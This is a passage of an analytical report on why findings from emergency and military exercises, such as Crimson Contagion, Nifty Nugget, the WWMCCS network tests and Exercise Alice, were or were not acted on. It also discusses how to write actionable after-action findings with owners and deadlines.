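| December 9, 2019 | Date of the covering message from Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise |
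| December 31, 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan, China, report a cluster of pneumonia cases |
| January 2020 | Date on the final report |
| January 21, 2020 | CDC announces the first confirmed US case of Covid-19 |
| January 31, 2020 | HHS declares a public health emergency |
| February 24, 2020 | The White House sends Congress a $2.5 billion spending request |
| March 6, 2020 | The president signs an $8.3 billion emergency spending law |
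| March 13, 2020 | Agencies issue an adapted pandemic plan, and the president declares a nationwide emergency |

Kadlec's message came 115 days after the exercise ended. That was faster than the Cygnus report, which took about nine months, but it left only 43 days to act on the recommendations before the first US case was announced. Kadlec asked the participating organizations to write agreed solutions into their plans and procedures, but neither he nor the report set any deadlines.

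### Ignored, or out of time?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recorded officials' explanations for not acting on the findings in *Biodefense* (2021). HHS officials said they had not been able to address the findings because they were busy responding to Covid-19, and FEMA officials said they could not put solutions in place before the response began.

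The dates are consistent with that account, and "ignored" is unfair to people who had built the exercise series to work on this problem and were still writing up the results. But lack of time excuses inaction only on findings that were new in August 2019, and many were not.

The confusion over who leads is the clearest case. At an earlier 90-minute tabletop exercise, Senior Officials Exercise 18-5, the departments' deputies agreed that HHS would lead in an influenza pandemic and would work with FEMA on the briefings for senior leaders. At the May 2019 seminar, officials confirmed that HHS would produce a single briefing for the whole government. On the first day of the August exercise, HHS sent its briefing to the National Security Council. On the second day, FEMA sent its own, using its normal template and mailing list, and some of the information differed from HHS's. Officials had agreed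 on the fix twice and it still failed, which suggests that nobody had changed FEMA's routine to match.

Agencies revised the Biological Incident Annex in 2017 to incorporate lessons from the 2009 pandemic, Ebola and Zika, but participants in the 2019 exercise found that it still did not describe a response led by HHS. HHS recommended returning to the organizational structures that FEMA had proposed when the agencies were drafting the first versions of the two plans, so at least one possible solution was available before the exercise.

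Crisis standards of care are the rules for treating patients when there are not enough resources for everyone. At the department's request, the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, issued guidance on them in 2009 and a fuller framework in 2012. In 2019 some participating states had mature plans and others had none. On the first day of the exercise, the HHS regional office for New England asked for help putting these standards into effect, and it had not received an answer by the end. British planners had left the same question unresolved after Cygnus.

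The evidence is thinner elsewhere. After a 2010 exercise on an anthrax attack, the Department of Homeland Security reported that state and local governments needed to know better what information each federal agency would require, which is close to the 2019 finding about the missing template. GAO also cites CDC's trouble in 2014 in coordinating safety procedures for Ebola responders with the State Department. That belongs under the same broad heading as the confusion over roles in 2019, but it is a different fault, and correcting it would not have helped in Crimson Contagion. (GAO's wider review of 19 after-action reports also found coordination and information problems throughout the decade.)

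The shortage of money was also known before the exercise. Congress had rarely put anything into the Public Health Emergency Fund, which has existed in law since 1983, and HHS had needed special appropriations in earlier outbreaks.

The government therefore had several years, not five months, to fix the fault that mattered most to the federal response. The officials' account is more convincing for the smaller, procedural faults first found in August. Even for those, the evidence is mainly their own statements, because GAO did not check the status of individual corrective actions and noted that agencies might have dealt with some of them. HHS does not appear to have published a progress record like the British one, which gives a status for each finding.

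### What five months could have fixed

| Correction | Who had to act | Feasible by mid-January 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for redirecting grants; a standard form for requesting supplies; a clear schedule of calls; accounts on FEMA's system | HHS, CDC and FEMA staff | Yes, mostly within weeks |
| One briefing for the White House; one route for state requests | Leaders of HHS, CDC and FEMA | Yes, if they agreed and told their staffs |
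| Revised pandemic plans | FEMA, HHS and other departments | An interim version, probably |
| Clarified presidential directives | The White House | Possibly, by executive order |
| A $10 billion fund; changes to disaster law | Congress | Very unlikely |
| Domestic production of masks, syringes and vaccine ingredients | Congress, HHS and manufacturers | No; this takes years |

The feasibility column is a judgment based on some evidence. HHS did not need to design a supply request form because it could adopt FEMA's existing one, the 213RR. HHS and CDC also lacked contact details for many of the state press officers who handle information in a pandemic, which a few days of phone calls would have fixed. FEMA normally reviews its annexes every two or three years, but agencies produced the adapted version of the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan less than eight weeks after the first US case, while running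 a response. An interim text was therefore feasible in the autumn of 2019.

These repairs would have helped a little in 2020. Officials in all ten states and five of the six FEMA regions that GAO interviewed described problems managing information early in the Covid-19 response, including inconsistent federal guidance. Eight of the ten states reported poor coordination between emergency managers and public health agencies, particularly over supplies. A better form would have gotten a state's request for masks to the right officials sooner, but there would still have been too few masks.

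The simpler corrections also depended on someone having the time and authority to make them. Most of the recommendations are directed at an organization, often HHS as a whole, and many are only to "consider" something. The report sets no deadlines and does not rank the recommendations, so those on grant letters have much the same standing as those on a new industrial base. An office with a few free weeks in the autumn would have had little guidance on where to start.

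### What became of the main findings

Once the emergency came, the government settled some of the legal questions within days. HHS had thought a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely under the Stafford Act, the law that gives access to FEMA's disaster money. The act had been used for a disease only in 2000, when New York and New Jersey received declarations over West Nile virus. On March 13, 2020, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the act, and by mid-April he had approved major-disaster declarations for all 50 states. In August 2019, participants had been unable to work out whether the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, could be used for medical supplies. An executive order on March 18, 2020 applied it to them. The main obstacle in these cases had been uncertainty, which lawyers could have reduced beforehand with little effort.

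The first emergency spending bill also became law faster than HHS had feared, 11 days after the White House's request rather than two months or more. However, the White House made that request 34 days after the first US case. A standing fund would have let HHS start buying in January, so the recommendation still looks sound. Congress paid for the Covid-19 response through emergency laws like this one and did not set up the $10 billion fund for the next pandemic.

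The outcome on leadership was a compromise. The adapted plan of March 13 added a White House task force and included options for either HHS or FEMA to lead. In practice, the head of FEMA, the HHS assistant secretary for preparedness and a CDC representative jointly ran a Unified Coordination Group, and FEMA did far more than the supporting role earlier plans had given it. Officials said that the next Biological Incident Annex would include lessons from both Crimson Contagion and Covid-19, and that they would revise the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan in 2021. Neither revision was complete when GAO reported in August 2021, two years after the exercise.

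In December 2022 Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate pandemic policy across departments. This was the closest Congress came to addressing the finding that HHS could not direct other departments. The office opened in 2023, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025. On supplies, the infrastructure law of November 2021 generally requires three departments, including HHS, to buy American-made protective equipment on contracts of at least two years, which gives manufacturers a more reliable customer. The requirement covers only some of the shortages HHS had listed, which also included vaccine ingredients, needles and syringes.

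## Cold War mobilization and command exercises: faults found, repeated and repaired

Crimson Contagion ran only once, so it cannot show whether its faults would have recurred. In the 1970s, the American armed forces held many of the same exercises every year, often with the same headquarters, and commanders could order subordinates to correct faults. The forces' records include some faults that returned year after year and others that were corrected.

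The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the US armed services, planned 41 series of exercises for fiscal year 1979 at a cost of about $148 million. Congress's audit agency, then named the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the program in *Improving The Effectiveness Of Joint Military Exercises* (1979). It looked closely at how two major commands handled their exercise findings. Both noticed their faults easily but had struggled for years to act on them.

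### The same faults three years running

The after-action reports on CRESTED CAP, the yearly air reinforcement exercise, recorded the same two faults in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Units arrived without all of their field and life-support gear, which strained the host base, and weapons loading crews were not trained and qualified on the munitions they were meant to load. Because both faults are specific, their recurrence is stronger evidence that they went unfixed than a repeated heading would be.

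The auditors noticed other repeats and suspected that they had missed many more, because the main headings in the CRESTED CAP reports changed from year to year and the same deficiency appeared under different ones. Officials at US Air Forces in Europe, which compiled the reports, believed that people were acting on the deficiencies. But they acknowledged that they could not be sure, because they often had no time to look for recurring problems.

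The missing gear was a problem for the host base rather than for the units that had left it at home, which may help explain why those units kept leaving it behind.

US European Command, which was responsible for all American forces in the region, did little systematic analysis of after-action reports and blamed a shortage of staff. Its exercise division had received only the executive summary of the report on REFORGER 77, the Army's yearly reinforcement exercise. GAO thought the division did not get full reports because it did not use them, and division officials said they needed them only for general information. US Army, Europe, monitored about 68 exercises a year. In April 1978 an inspector general's survey had recommended six more posts for its exercise division, but the new staff had not arrived when the auditors visited.

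The Army headquarters was developing a computer database to store exercise findings and track the unresolved ones. The officer in charge could not say when it would work, and it was the last of his four top priorities. The Air Force headquarters already had a working database, although it covered only problems of coordination between organizations. Its staff had filed each problem under many headings, which addressed the trouble with the CRESTED CAP reports. The auditors searched it for words such as "readiness" and "realism" and concluded that it could identify weaknesses and help in planning later exercises. But the Air Force made little use of it, and one official described it as very obscure. Better software would not have been enough, because nobody had the job of reading the results and pressing for corrections.

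The list of recurring faults is probably also too short, because the exercises were easier than a war would be. During REFORGER 79, a battalion from Kansas drew ammunition from stocks in Germany in what the auditors called a smooth and efficient operation, but many ordnance staff based in Europe had helped. Those staff said the battalion should have managed alone with the written instructions, and that very little of their help would be available in wartime. Another battalion had been preparing for the exercise for more than a year. An exercise run this way can be reported as a success without showing whether the units could do the job unaided.

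US Readiness Command, which ran joint exercises for forces based in the United States, had begun to do better. In April 1978 it set up a group to reform its exercises. Under the new system, participants had to propose corrective actions for selected deficiencies, and the command's staff judged whether the proposals were adequate. The command divided its work into 13 subjects, such as air defense, communications and logistics, each with a manager who followed up the deficiencies and had to make sure a later exercise tested any doubtful correction in an important area. These managers also took part in the command's daily operations, so a finding did not have to go from an exercise office to a separate operations office before anyone could act on it.

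GAO predicted that the system would substantially solve the problem, but it based this prediction on the system's design because the command had only partly installed it. GAO recommended that the Joint Chiefs make sure every major command had an effective follow-up system, and defense officials generally agreed with the audit's recommendations. The audit covers CRESTED CAP only up to 1978 and does not show whether later units brought their gear.

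### A network that failed more often than it worked

Readiness Command also had the worst results in a separate series of tests of a computer network. The network was part of the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS, pronounced "wimex"), a collection of warning sensors, command posts, computers and communications lines that linked the president and the secretary of defense with American commanders around the world. Pearson (2000) tells the system's history from official records and the press in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*.

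In the early 1970s the Defense Department installed standard Honeywell computers throughout the system. They were built for batch processing, or working through a queue of jobs, and coped badly when many users wanted answers at once. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless wanted to connect them so that commanders could confer and exchange data in a crisis. Staff practiced for weeks for a June 1976 demonstration of the prototype network without completing a full run. The Joint Chiefs postponed the trials planned for July, and engineers wrote emergency software patches. When the trials took place that fall, several commands called the network's reliability a "critical problem".

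Its next test was Prime Target 77, a military exercise held from March 1 to 16, 1977. Six sites used the network, and four of them kept statistics.

| Site | Attempts to use the network | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Command | 124 | 54 | 44% |
| Atlantic Command | 295 | 132 | 45% |
| Tactical Air Command | 63 | 44 | 70% |
| Readiness Command | 290 | 247 | 85% |
| Total | 772 | 477 | 62% |

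The outages lasted longer than those of the previous fall, and when one site failed, the whole network now seemed to fail too.

On July 18, 1977, the Joint Chiefs approved the requirements for turning the prototype into an operational network, though nobody had changed its hardware or software since the exercise. Pearson offers two explanations. Supporters of the network may have wanted a decision before the full figures from Prime Target came out. Many in the Pentagon also believed in an "evolutionary" approach, in which the military puts a system into use early and fixes problems as they appear. This is a reasonable way to develop new technology, and a prototype ought to have faults, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a fault is gone before the system moves to the next stage.

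After the figures came out, the Joint Chiefs asked the Defense Communications Agency, which was developing the network, to find the causes. Its engineers found that a site had no other way into the network if its computer failed. The machines that passed messages between sites were fragile and hard to restart, trained operators were scarce, and spare parts were often missing or defective. The emergency patches contained errors of their own. The engineers thought that fixing the design, hardware and software would greatly improve reliability but would take considerable work.

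John Bradley, who worked at the agency, had already been warning that the network did not work. When he could not get his superiors to act, he complained to a member of the National Security Council staff, and in April 1977 he put his complaints in a letter. The agency fired him two months later for, among other things, "making false and misleading statements". He then spoke to reporters on the record, and the articles that followed led Congress to order an audit of the system's computers.

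### Four warnings about electrical power

The network's weakness in bad weather is one of its easiest faults to trace through the records. The engineers who studied the Prime Target failures reported that the message-passing machines went down during electrical storms and when the voltage fluctuated. On October 25, 1978, a team reviewing government computers for President Carter reported that few major WWMCCS sites had uninterruptible or backup power. At two important commands, the computers went down whenever lightning struck the commercial power lines.

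Less than four weeks later, members of an American religious settlement at Jonestown, Guyana, killed a visiting congressman, and more than 900 people then died there in a mass poisoning. The Joint Chiefs considered sending troops and conferred over the network with Readiness Command in Florida. A thunderstorm cut the power in Florida and broke the connection. The power soon returned, but the Florida computer still listed the Joint Chiefs' team as signed on and blocked it from signing on again. Specialists gave the team a new code name to get around this, but by then it had been out of touch with Readiness Command for more than an hour.

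In December 1979, a GAO audit prompted by Bradley's complaints found that most of the system's computers still lacked an independent source of power. The audit report was separate from the GAO's report on exercises and was dated three days later.

Pentagon officials replied to criticism of the Guyana episode that the network's 12 sites had been available for an average of 95.5 percent of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 38 percent of attempts that succeeded in Prime Target, because a site can be running while nobody can reach it. During the Guyana crisis, an officer in the Pentagon who tried to reach the Florida computer got the message "Remote Host Dead" for 20 minutes, although the computer was working normally and the fault was in the line between them. Pearson gives no failure rates for the 1978 and 1980 exercises, so the size of any improvement since Prime Target is unknown.

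### From patches to a replacement

The 1979 audit of the WWMCCS computers found that no single person or organization was responsible for budgeting, funding and managing them, and that they had improved little, if at all, since the program began in 1966. The Pentagon had just rejected a plan to give the Defense Communications Agency control of WWMCCS computing and engineering. The agency's director, Samuel Gravely, had drawn up the plan in February 1979 at a senior official's request, but the military services objected fiercely because they expected to lose some of their money and staff to the agency. The Pentagon instead created a new directorate under the Joint Chiefs to plan command systems and gave Gravely's agency a smaller set of extra duties.

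The services objected on principle as well as out of self-interest. They regarded the conduct of war as their job. The new arrangements were meant to support a strategy of fighting a long nuclear war under central control, which some officers thought was a fantasy that would be paid for from their budgets. But as a result, there was still no single authority over the whole network responsible for handling complaints about it.

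Congress ordered the Defense Department to plan a replacement. As a stopgap, the department signed an eight-year maintenance contract with Honeywell in 1980 and spent more than $100 million on upgrades over the following years. In July 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved the WWMCCS Information System, which was to replace 78 of the 83 Honeywell computers and much of their software. Honeywell had helped force the decision by announcing that it would stop maintaining the operating software by January 1986. The new program also had a joint manager in charge of the whole modernization.

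The main contractor started work in October 1983, more than six years after Prime Target. A February 1988 GAO audit, which Pearson cites, is titled *Upgrades Allow Deferral of $500 Million Computer Acquisition*. The stopgap repairs had apparently worked well enough to make the permanent one less urgent. The Defense Department replaced WWMCCS in 1996 with a new network, the Global Command and Control System.

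### Nifty Nugget, October 1978

Nifty Nugget was the United States' first full-scale simulated mobilization in many years. For 21 days, 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies tried to reinforce American forces in Europe against an invented attack by the Soviet Union and its allies, in a simulation that moved no troops or supplies. Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983) described the exercise using a June 1980 Pentagon report and interviews with officials, while the detailed results were still secret. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, which was seeking money for transport aircraft, so the article's judgments about airlift should be read with some caution.

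The plans called for about 400,000 troops and 350,000 tons of ammunition to cross the Atlantic. Much of this never arrived, and the United States lost the simulated war. One of the exercise's planners said the Army "was simply attrited to death", because its guns had no shells and its tanks had no fuel or spare parts.

The military had separate war plans for different regions, and when several took effect at once, they required far more planes than existed. Air Force officials estimated afterward that carrying all the largest equipment by air would have taken perhaps ten times the 77 C-5 transports they had. The planes they had were also short of spare parts. Europe had too few hospitals to treat the wounded, so the Air Force had to fly many of them home. For every three flights of patients to the United States, one aircraft had to carry the medical kits back to Europe. When the kits ran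 out, many of the wounded traveled in planes without seats, galleys or latrines.

Three separate agencies handled transport by air, sea and land, and they coordinated haphazardly. The computers issued orders from prepared plans and could not adapt when events differed from those plans. When commanders decided to send a Marine unit to Iceland, staff had to remove the plans from the computer and recalculate them by hand, and lost six days of airlift as a result.

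One of the worst failures involved American civilians in Europe. Nearly a million of them fled for home and crowded into military bases that were already overloaded. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was supposed to look after them, but it had assigned the whole task to one official, who had retired just before the exercise, and nobody had replaced him.

Civilian agencies generally had not taken mobilization seriously and knew little about what it would demand of them. The country had no register of young men for a draft. Many emergency powers would take effect only after the president declared a national emergency, and no single document listed his options. Petite Nugget, a week-long exercise held just beforehand, had also shown that industry probably could not supply new equipment in the early months of a war that came with little warning.

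General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, credited the exercise's "no-fault" climate, in which nobody would be fired for a failure, with making it so instructive. Players therefore had little reason to hide how badly things were going. The policy had not extended to Bradley, who lost his job the year before for describing faults in the equipment the players used.

### What became of Nifty Nugget's findings

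The Pentagon and Congress took up most of the main findings, with uneven results.

| Finding in 1978 | Action taken | Position by 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Three transport agencies planned separately | A Joint Deployment Agency to combine their plans, with a shared system matching loads to planes and ships | Mix-ups continued in 1980; officials considered them solved in 1983 |
| No quick way to draft civilians, and uneven powers to call up manpower | Draft registration; a higher limit on reservists called up before a national emergency, from 50,000 to 100,000 | In force |
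| Civilian agencies unprepared | The creation of FEMA, a federal mobilization plan, and a board with 12 working groups across the government | Structures in place; little public evidence of how they would perform |
| Too few transport aircraft | Work on existing planes and purchases of new ones | Improving, but more slowly than officials had hoped |
| Industry unable to increase production quickly | A proposal to buy long-lead parts in advance | Waiting for money from Congress |

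In November 1980 the Joint Chiefs held Proud Spirit, a 13-day exercise that could have shown how many of these repairs worked, but they made it easier than Nifty Nugget. The scenario had a crisis in Europe but no fighting, and the organizers assumed that most American civilians had already gone home in good order. The exercise therefore could not show whether the government could now handle a million evacuees.

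Even so, staff again failed to match aircraft with their loads. One WWMCCS computer received so many queries from commanders about where their units were that it put the queries into storage, and technicians needed 12 hours to retrieve them. Rifles were so scarce that procurement officers considered ordering them from South Korea. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said the exercise had "verified the validity of many of the remedial actions" and that the Joint Deployment Agency managed deployment better than the old arrangement. The agency may have improved planning while the computers it depended on hindered its work.

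Proud Saber, in November 1982, was more demanding in some ways. Its scenario was a ten-day global crisis, and the services carried out real movements alongside the paper exercise. The Air Force flew 882 passengers and 34 tons of cargo on 13 missions. In Oklahoma, more than 600 soldiers drove to an air base and loaded 940 tons of equipment onto 32 transport planes within 36 hours, although the planes stayed on the ground. A senior Pentagon official concluded that the country was "in a markedly better position" and reported big improvements in calling up the reserves.

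These movements were a fair test of whether units could follow the new procedures, but they showed little about capacity, because 882 passengers are a tiny fraction of the 400,000 troops in Nifty Nugget's plans. Weinberger still listed equipment shortages and weak industrial production among the problems. Air Force Magazine's account of Proud Saber relies on Pentagon officials and cites no independent evaluation. On that evidence, the repairs to coordination probably worked, at least on a small scale, but the country still lacked the planes, parts and factories for a large war.

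It is also hard to say how much of the change the exercise caused. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the seizure of American hostages in Iran, both in 1979, made Congress far more willing to pay for airlift and to accept draft registration. One Air Force officer said that the military had long known about the shortcomings and that Nifty Nugget "brought them home to the civilian sector of the government". Another said it had given the service "great political leverage". The exercise seems to have given officials in other departments firsthand experience of problems the armed forces had complained about, and events abroad then made those problems urgent.

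### A training tape in the nuclear warning system

Much about nuclear command exercises remains secret, and the public record seldom shows how a fault found in one was repaired. The record is fuller for an accidental false alarm in November 1979, which began with an exercise scenario and exposed a weakness in how the military trained.

The alarm happened at the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile and air attacks, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD also had to use the standard WWMCCS computers, which did not suit its work. In 1977 its deputy commander for operations pointed to 49 outstanding requests for changes that he considered essential. In 1978 GAO recommended letting NORAD use other equipment, but the Pentagon refused. NORAD then adopted a lower standard, called "equivalent operational capability", and in September 1979 declared that its new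 computer system had met it. Many people took this to mean that the new system was no better than the 1960s system it replaced.

On November 9, 1979, a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into NORAD's live computers, and the warning displays presented its simulated Soviet submarine missile attack as real. Officers soon doubted the attack because the radar and satellite sites they checked with had detected no launch. As a precaution, bomber crews stood by, the missile force went on low-level alert, and fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off. NORAD was certain of the cause only after the first warheads would have landed if the attack had been real.

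To fix the problem, NORAD stopped training and testing on the computers it used to watch for real missiles. It built a separate facility in Colorado Springs for $16 million and had it working within a year. According to Pearson, no false alert of that type happened again.

Another weakness appeared on June 3, 1980, when Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received a warning of missiles heading for the United States and its bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no missiles. To find the cause, NORAD kept running the same equipment in the same arrangement and waited for the error to recur, which it did three days later. Engineers traced it to a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. In the messages NORAD continually sent to check its lines, a row of zeros meant no missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

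NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. It added software that compared outgoing messages with the data behind them, and displays that showed its staff what other command posts were receiving. It also required its commander to approve every outgoing warning. These measures addressed both the faulty chip and the general weakness that one faulty part could produce a believable attack warning.

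### Why some repairs succeeded

NORAD's faults were easier to repair for several reasons. Their causes were specific, and NORAD ran the computers and could change its own procedures. The training facility needed outside approval, but top Pentagon officials considered it so urgent that they completed the purchase in two months, when the process could take 18. NORAD was also under pressure because the false alarms had frightened the public, the Soviet government had complained, and two senators were investigating.

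Those senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, reported in October 1980 on a broader weakness that NORAD could not repair alone. Four Air Force organizations divided up the work of building, running and connecting the warning system and interpreting its data, and nobody managed it as a whole. This finding received the same public attention as the false alarms, but it appears to have been less fully addressed. In July 1989, GAO published an audit, also cited by Pearson, called *Attack Warning: Better Management Required to Resolve NORAD Integration Deficiencies*. The title suggests that management was still a problem nine years later, though it does not show that the arrangements of 1980 were unchanged.

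The Joint Deployment Agency had a similar difficulty, because it had to combine the plans of the three transport agencies but did not command them. A July 1986 GAO audit was titled *Authority Issues Affect Joint System Development*. In 1987 the Defense Department created the US Transportation Command, which had authority the agency had lacked. Nifty Nugget's finding about coordination thus led to a useful partial repair within about two years and a stronger one after nearly nine.

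Even a narrow fault with one responsible body does not always get fixed. The Air Force alone was responsible for the missing gear at CRESTED CAP, which should have been much cheaper to correct than a network or a fleet of aircraft, but nobody was in a position to notice if the problem recurred. The false alarm at NORAD reached the newspapers, while the missing gear was one entry in a long report that few people read. Readiness Command's subject managers gave ordinary faults some of that attention, since one person was responsible for asking about each fault before the next exercise.

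The interests of those who had to act also seem to have mattered. The Air Force wanted more aircraft and could use Nifty Nugget's finding about airlift to argue for them. Acting on the findings about WWMCCS meant giving a central body some control of the services' computers, which the services resisted for years.

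## Writing a finding that can be acted on and giving it an owner

NORAD could fix its false alarms quickly because its engineers had found the exact cause and its commander controlled the equipment. Most exercise findings start without either advantage. The report's writers have to work out why something failed and how to fix it, and then someone with the power to make that change has to take responsibility for making it.

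### The parts of a usable finding

A finding that others can act on describes a failure observers saw, its cause, a corrective action, and a measure of whether the action worked.

The account of the failure needs a time, a place and a consequence, so that the people involved can confirm or dispute it. To find the cause, reviewers can keep asking why the failure happened until they reach something a person could change. Stopping at "staff were confused" is too early, because the confusion may have come from missing training or from two plans that disagree, and training people on conflicting plans won't help. The measure should describe how people or systems will perform afterward. FEMA's Central City seminar had no such measure.

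Writers also have to decide how general to make a finding. The disaster researcher Erik Auf der Heide blamed recurring problems partly on recommendations so tied to one event that they meant nothing elsewhere. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, a review of the evidence on such reports, recommends balancing the details of an incident with the general capabilities it tested. A finding probably needs both details for its owner and a standard label so that people elsewhere can search for it. Searching is harder when headings change, as they did in the CRESTED CAP reports.

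### What researchers found when they read the reports

Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, analyzed 91 reports from a federal database in which American agencies share lessons. Fifty-five covered the 2009–10 influenza pandemic and 36 covered hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. State health departments wrote 48 of the 91 reports, and county and city departments wrote most of the rest.

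Many of the recommendations were too generic to act on. One agency called for a "robust" emergency communication plan but could not describe what it would contain. Another wanted information given "in an effective way". Many reports also lacked specific examples of what had gone wrong and any analysis of root causes. The researchers didn't count how often these faults occurred. They included only reports with enough structure and information to analyze, so the reports in the database as a whole were probably worse.

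Some agencies wrote better findings. One noticed that it approved public messages in the emergency by the same process it used on an ordinary day, which slowed their release, and suggested preparing approved messages in advance. This short finding includes both a cause and a remedy that the agency could carry out itself.

Patel (2019), in *Quality Assessment of After Action Reports*, scored the methods behind 38 reports from 20 US states for a committee of the National Academies. She used a European checklist of 11 criteria worth up to two points each. The average score was about 5 out of 22, and the highest was 16. Reports on real events averaged 6.61, while reports on exercises averaged 3.

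Only one report fully explained how its authors had gathered and analyzed their evidence. None mentioned looking for evidence against its own conclusions or checking them with the people who had supplied the information. The reports scored highest on "use of theory", but mostly because their authors had copied the wording of FEMA's template. Outside consultants wrote two of the three highest-scoring reports.

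A finding can be correct and useful even if its report scores low. Patel, a former evaluation director at a city health department, acknowledges that authors may have used sound methods but left them out of their reports because readers wanted the corrective actions, though she thinks the scores would have been low anyway. The reports also earned about half the available points for depth and insight, well above their marks for most other criteria. The bigger problem for follow-up is that a skeptical official can dismiss a finding when nobody can tell whether it came from 40 participants or from the two who spoke up at the meeting afterward.

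Neither study counted how often reports named an owner, but medicine offers a rough comparison. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* examined 140 local reviews of women's deaths in the UK and Ireland between 2012 and 2014. Of these, 88 percent contained actions or recommendations, 55 percent identified a timeline and a responsible person, and 14 percent included an audit. About a third had not examined contributory factors. These reviewers had a single death to explain and a national list of factors to work from. Emergency planners deal with dozens of agencies at once, so they may well do worse.

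### Rewriting "coordination should be improved"

"Poor coordination" can mean several different faults. Savoia and colleagues collected 179 statements about problems in running emergency operations centers and classed 19 of them as communication and coordination issues. About a third of the 19 concerned sections of the center that didn't talk to each other, another third concerned the center's contact with outside partners, and others concerned the news media. Someone told only to improve coordination can't tell which of these problems to fix.

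The example below is invented. A county and its six hospitals have rehearsed an influenza epidemic.

| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Coordination with hospitals was poor | At 8 p.m. the county's emergency center asked six hospitals how many intensive-care beds were free. Two did not answer. One counted beds that had no nurses, and the center sent it four patients it could not treat. |
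| Cause | None given | The request did not define a free bed. The center emailed office addresses that nobody checks at night, and no one has the job of keeping a list of night contacts. |
| Corrective action | Coordination should be improved | Write a request form that counts only staffed beds, and set up a duty phone number at each hospital |
| Owner | All partners | The county emergency manager |
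| Deadline | Ongoing | Form within 30 days; agreement signed by all six hospitals within 90 |
| Measure of success | None | In two unannounced tests at night, all six hospitals give a correct count within an hour |

The owner is the hardest part to get right, because the person responsible for fixing a problem may lack the authority to do it. The county emergency manager can write the form and keep the list, but she can't order a private hospital to answer the phone. The plan should therefore also say that if any hospital refuses to sign, the state health department will decide by a set date whether to make reporting a condition of its grants.

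The usable version of the finding would not add any beds, and a county could fix its phone list while ignoring a harder problem, its shortage of nurses. The hospitals could also pass the test with made-up numbers unless somebody checked the wards. Finding causes takes time, and an exercise like Crimson Contagion, with more than 30 findings, may produce more than its evaluators can properly investigate. It would be better to do this work for the five or six most serious findings than to write one weak sentence about all of them.

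When nobody knows the remedy, the corrective action can be a decision or a study, provided someone has to deliver it by a certain date. Several of the actions British officials drew up after Exercise Alice were of this sort.

### Exercise Alice and its 12 actions

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes Covid-19. An outbreak in South Korea in 2015 led the authorities to quarantine about 17,000 people. In February 2016 the British health department, NHS England and Public Health England rehearsed a MERS outbreak in England, with observers from Wales and Scotland. According to Hallett, the scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

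Participants in the exercise discussed many of the questions that ministers would face four years later. They debated whether isolation should be voluntary or enforced, whether the government could use hotels for it, and whether it had the legal right to restrict people's movement. They also asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak. Some suggested that the pragmatic answer was to ask people to isolate at home and have health specialists contact them daily.

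The exercise produced 12 actions. One was to develop a test procedure for MERS, with a plan for increasing testing capacity. Another was to write a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak. A third was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different groups of contacts, including people without symptoms. These actions were reasonably well written because each would have produced a document, so anyone could have checked whether it had been completed.

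But the health department, which had commissioned the exercise and was responsible for allocating the actions, never allocated them. Christopher Wormald, its most senior official from May 2016, told the inquiry that the department had pursued some of the actions partially, but not all of them completely. It never completed the briefing paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine as opposed to self-isolation. The department had a workstream on quarantine methods in East Asia, but put it on hold to reduce its workload, and it was still on hold in 2020.

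The missing paper would probably have taken the least work of any item on the list. In September 2020 the department concluded that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have let it start building testing systems earlier. After MERS, South Korea had created spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it could find cases and isolate carriers early. Britain could test and trace the contacts of only small numbers of people, and the head of Public Health England told the inquiry that nobody had acted before the pandemic to increase laboratory capacity for a surge. Officials also had no detailed comparison of quarantine and self-isolation, so they had to make that policy during the emergency.

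However, a briefing paper would not have built any laboratories. South Korea spent money and years on its system after an outbreak that frightened the country, and British ministers might have read about it and decided against the expense. Alice was also designed around a few dozen cases, so the testing plan it called for might have been far too small for Covid-19. The best argument for the 12 actions is that they would have put the choice to someone, but no one owned them, so no one had to decide.

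The department that failed to allocate the actions from Alice had the authority to assign most of them to its own staff or to the health agencies it worked with every day, so rivalry between departments does not explain the failure. Findings that cut across several departments are harder to assign.

### How many findings need several agencies

The best count of such findings comes from GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), the audit in which officials explained why they had not acted on Crimson Contagion. The auditors identified 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved at least two federal agencies. There were at least three every year, and 12 each in 2010 and 2014. Of the 71 with known scenarios, 24 rehearsed a deliberate attack and 22 an influenza pandemic.

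For 32 of the 74, the auditors could not obtain an after-action report or similar documentation. The agencies said that in some cases no one had written a report, in others no one could find it, and in others the agency had no authority to release it and could not identify who did. If an exercise had no report, fixing any weakness it revealed would have depended on someone remembering it.

The auditors then read 19 reports closely, 11 on exercises and eight on the real H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika responses. Of 507 findings, 225, or 44 percent, applied to the activities of two or more federal agencies. Seventy of these were strengths. The other 155 were areas for improvement:

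| Subject | Areas for improvement involving several agencies |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the response and its resources | 54 |
| Managing information | 52 |
| Developing, exercising and updating plans | 22 |
| Other, such as public messages and work with foreign governments | 27 |

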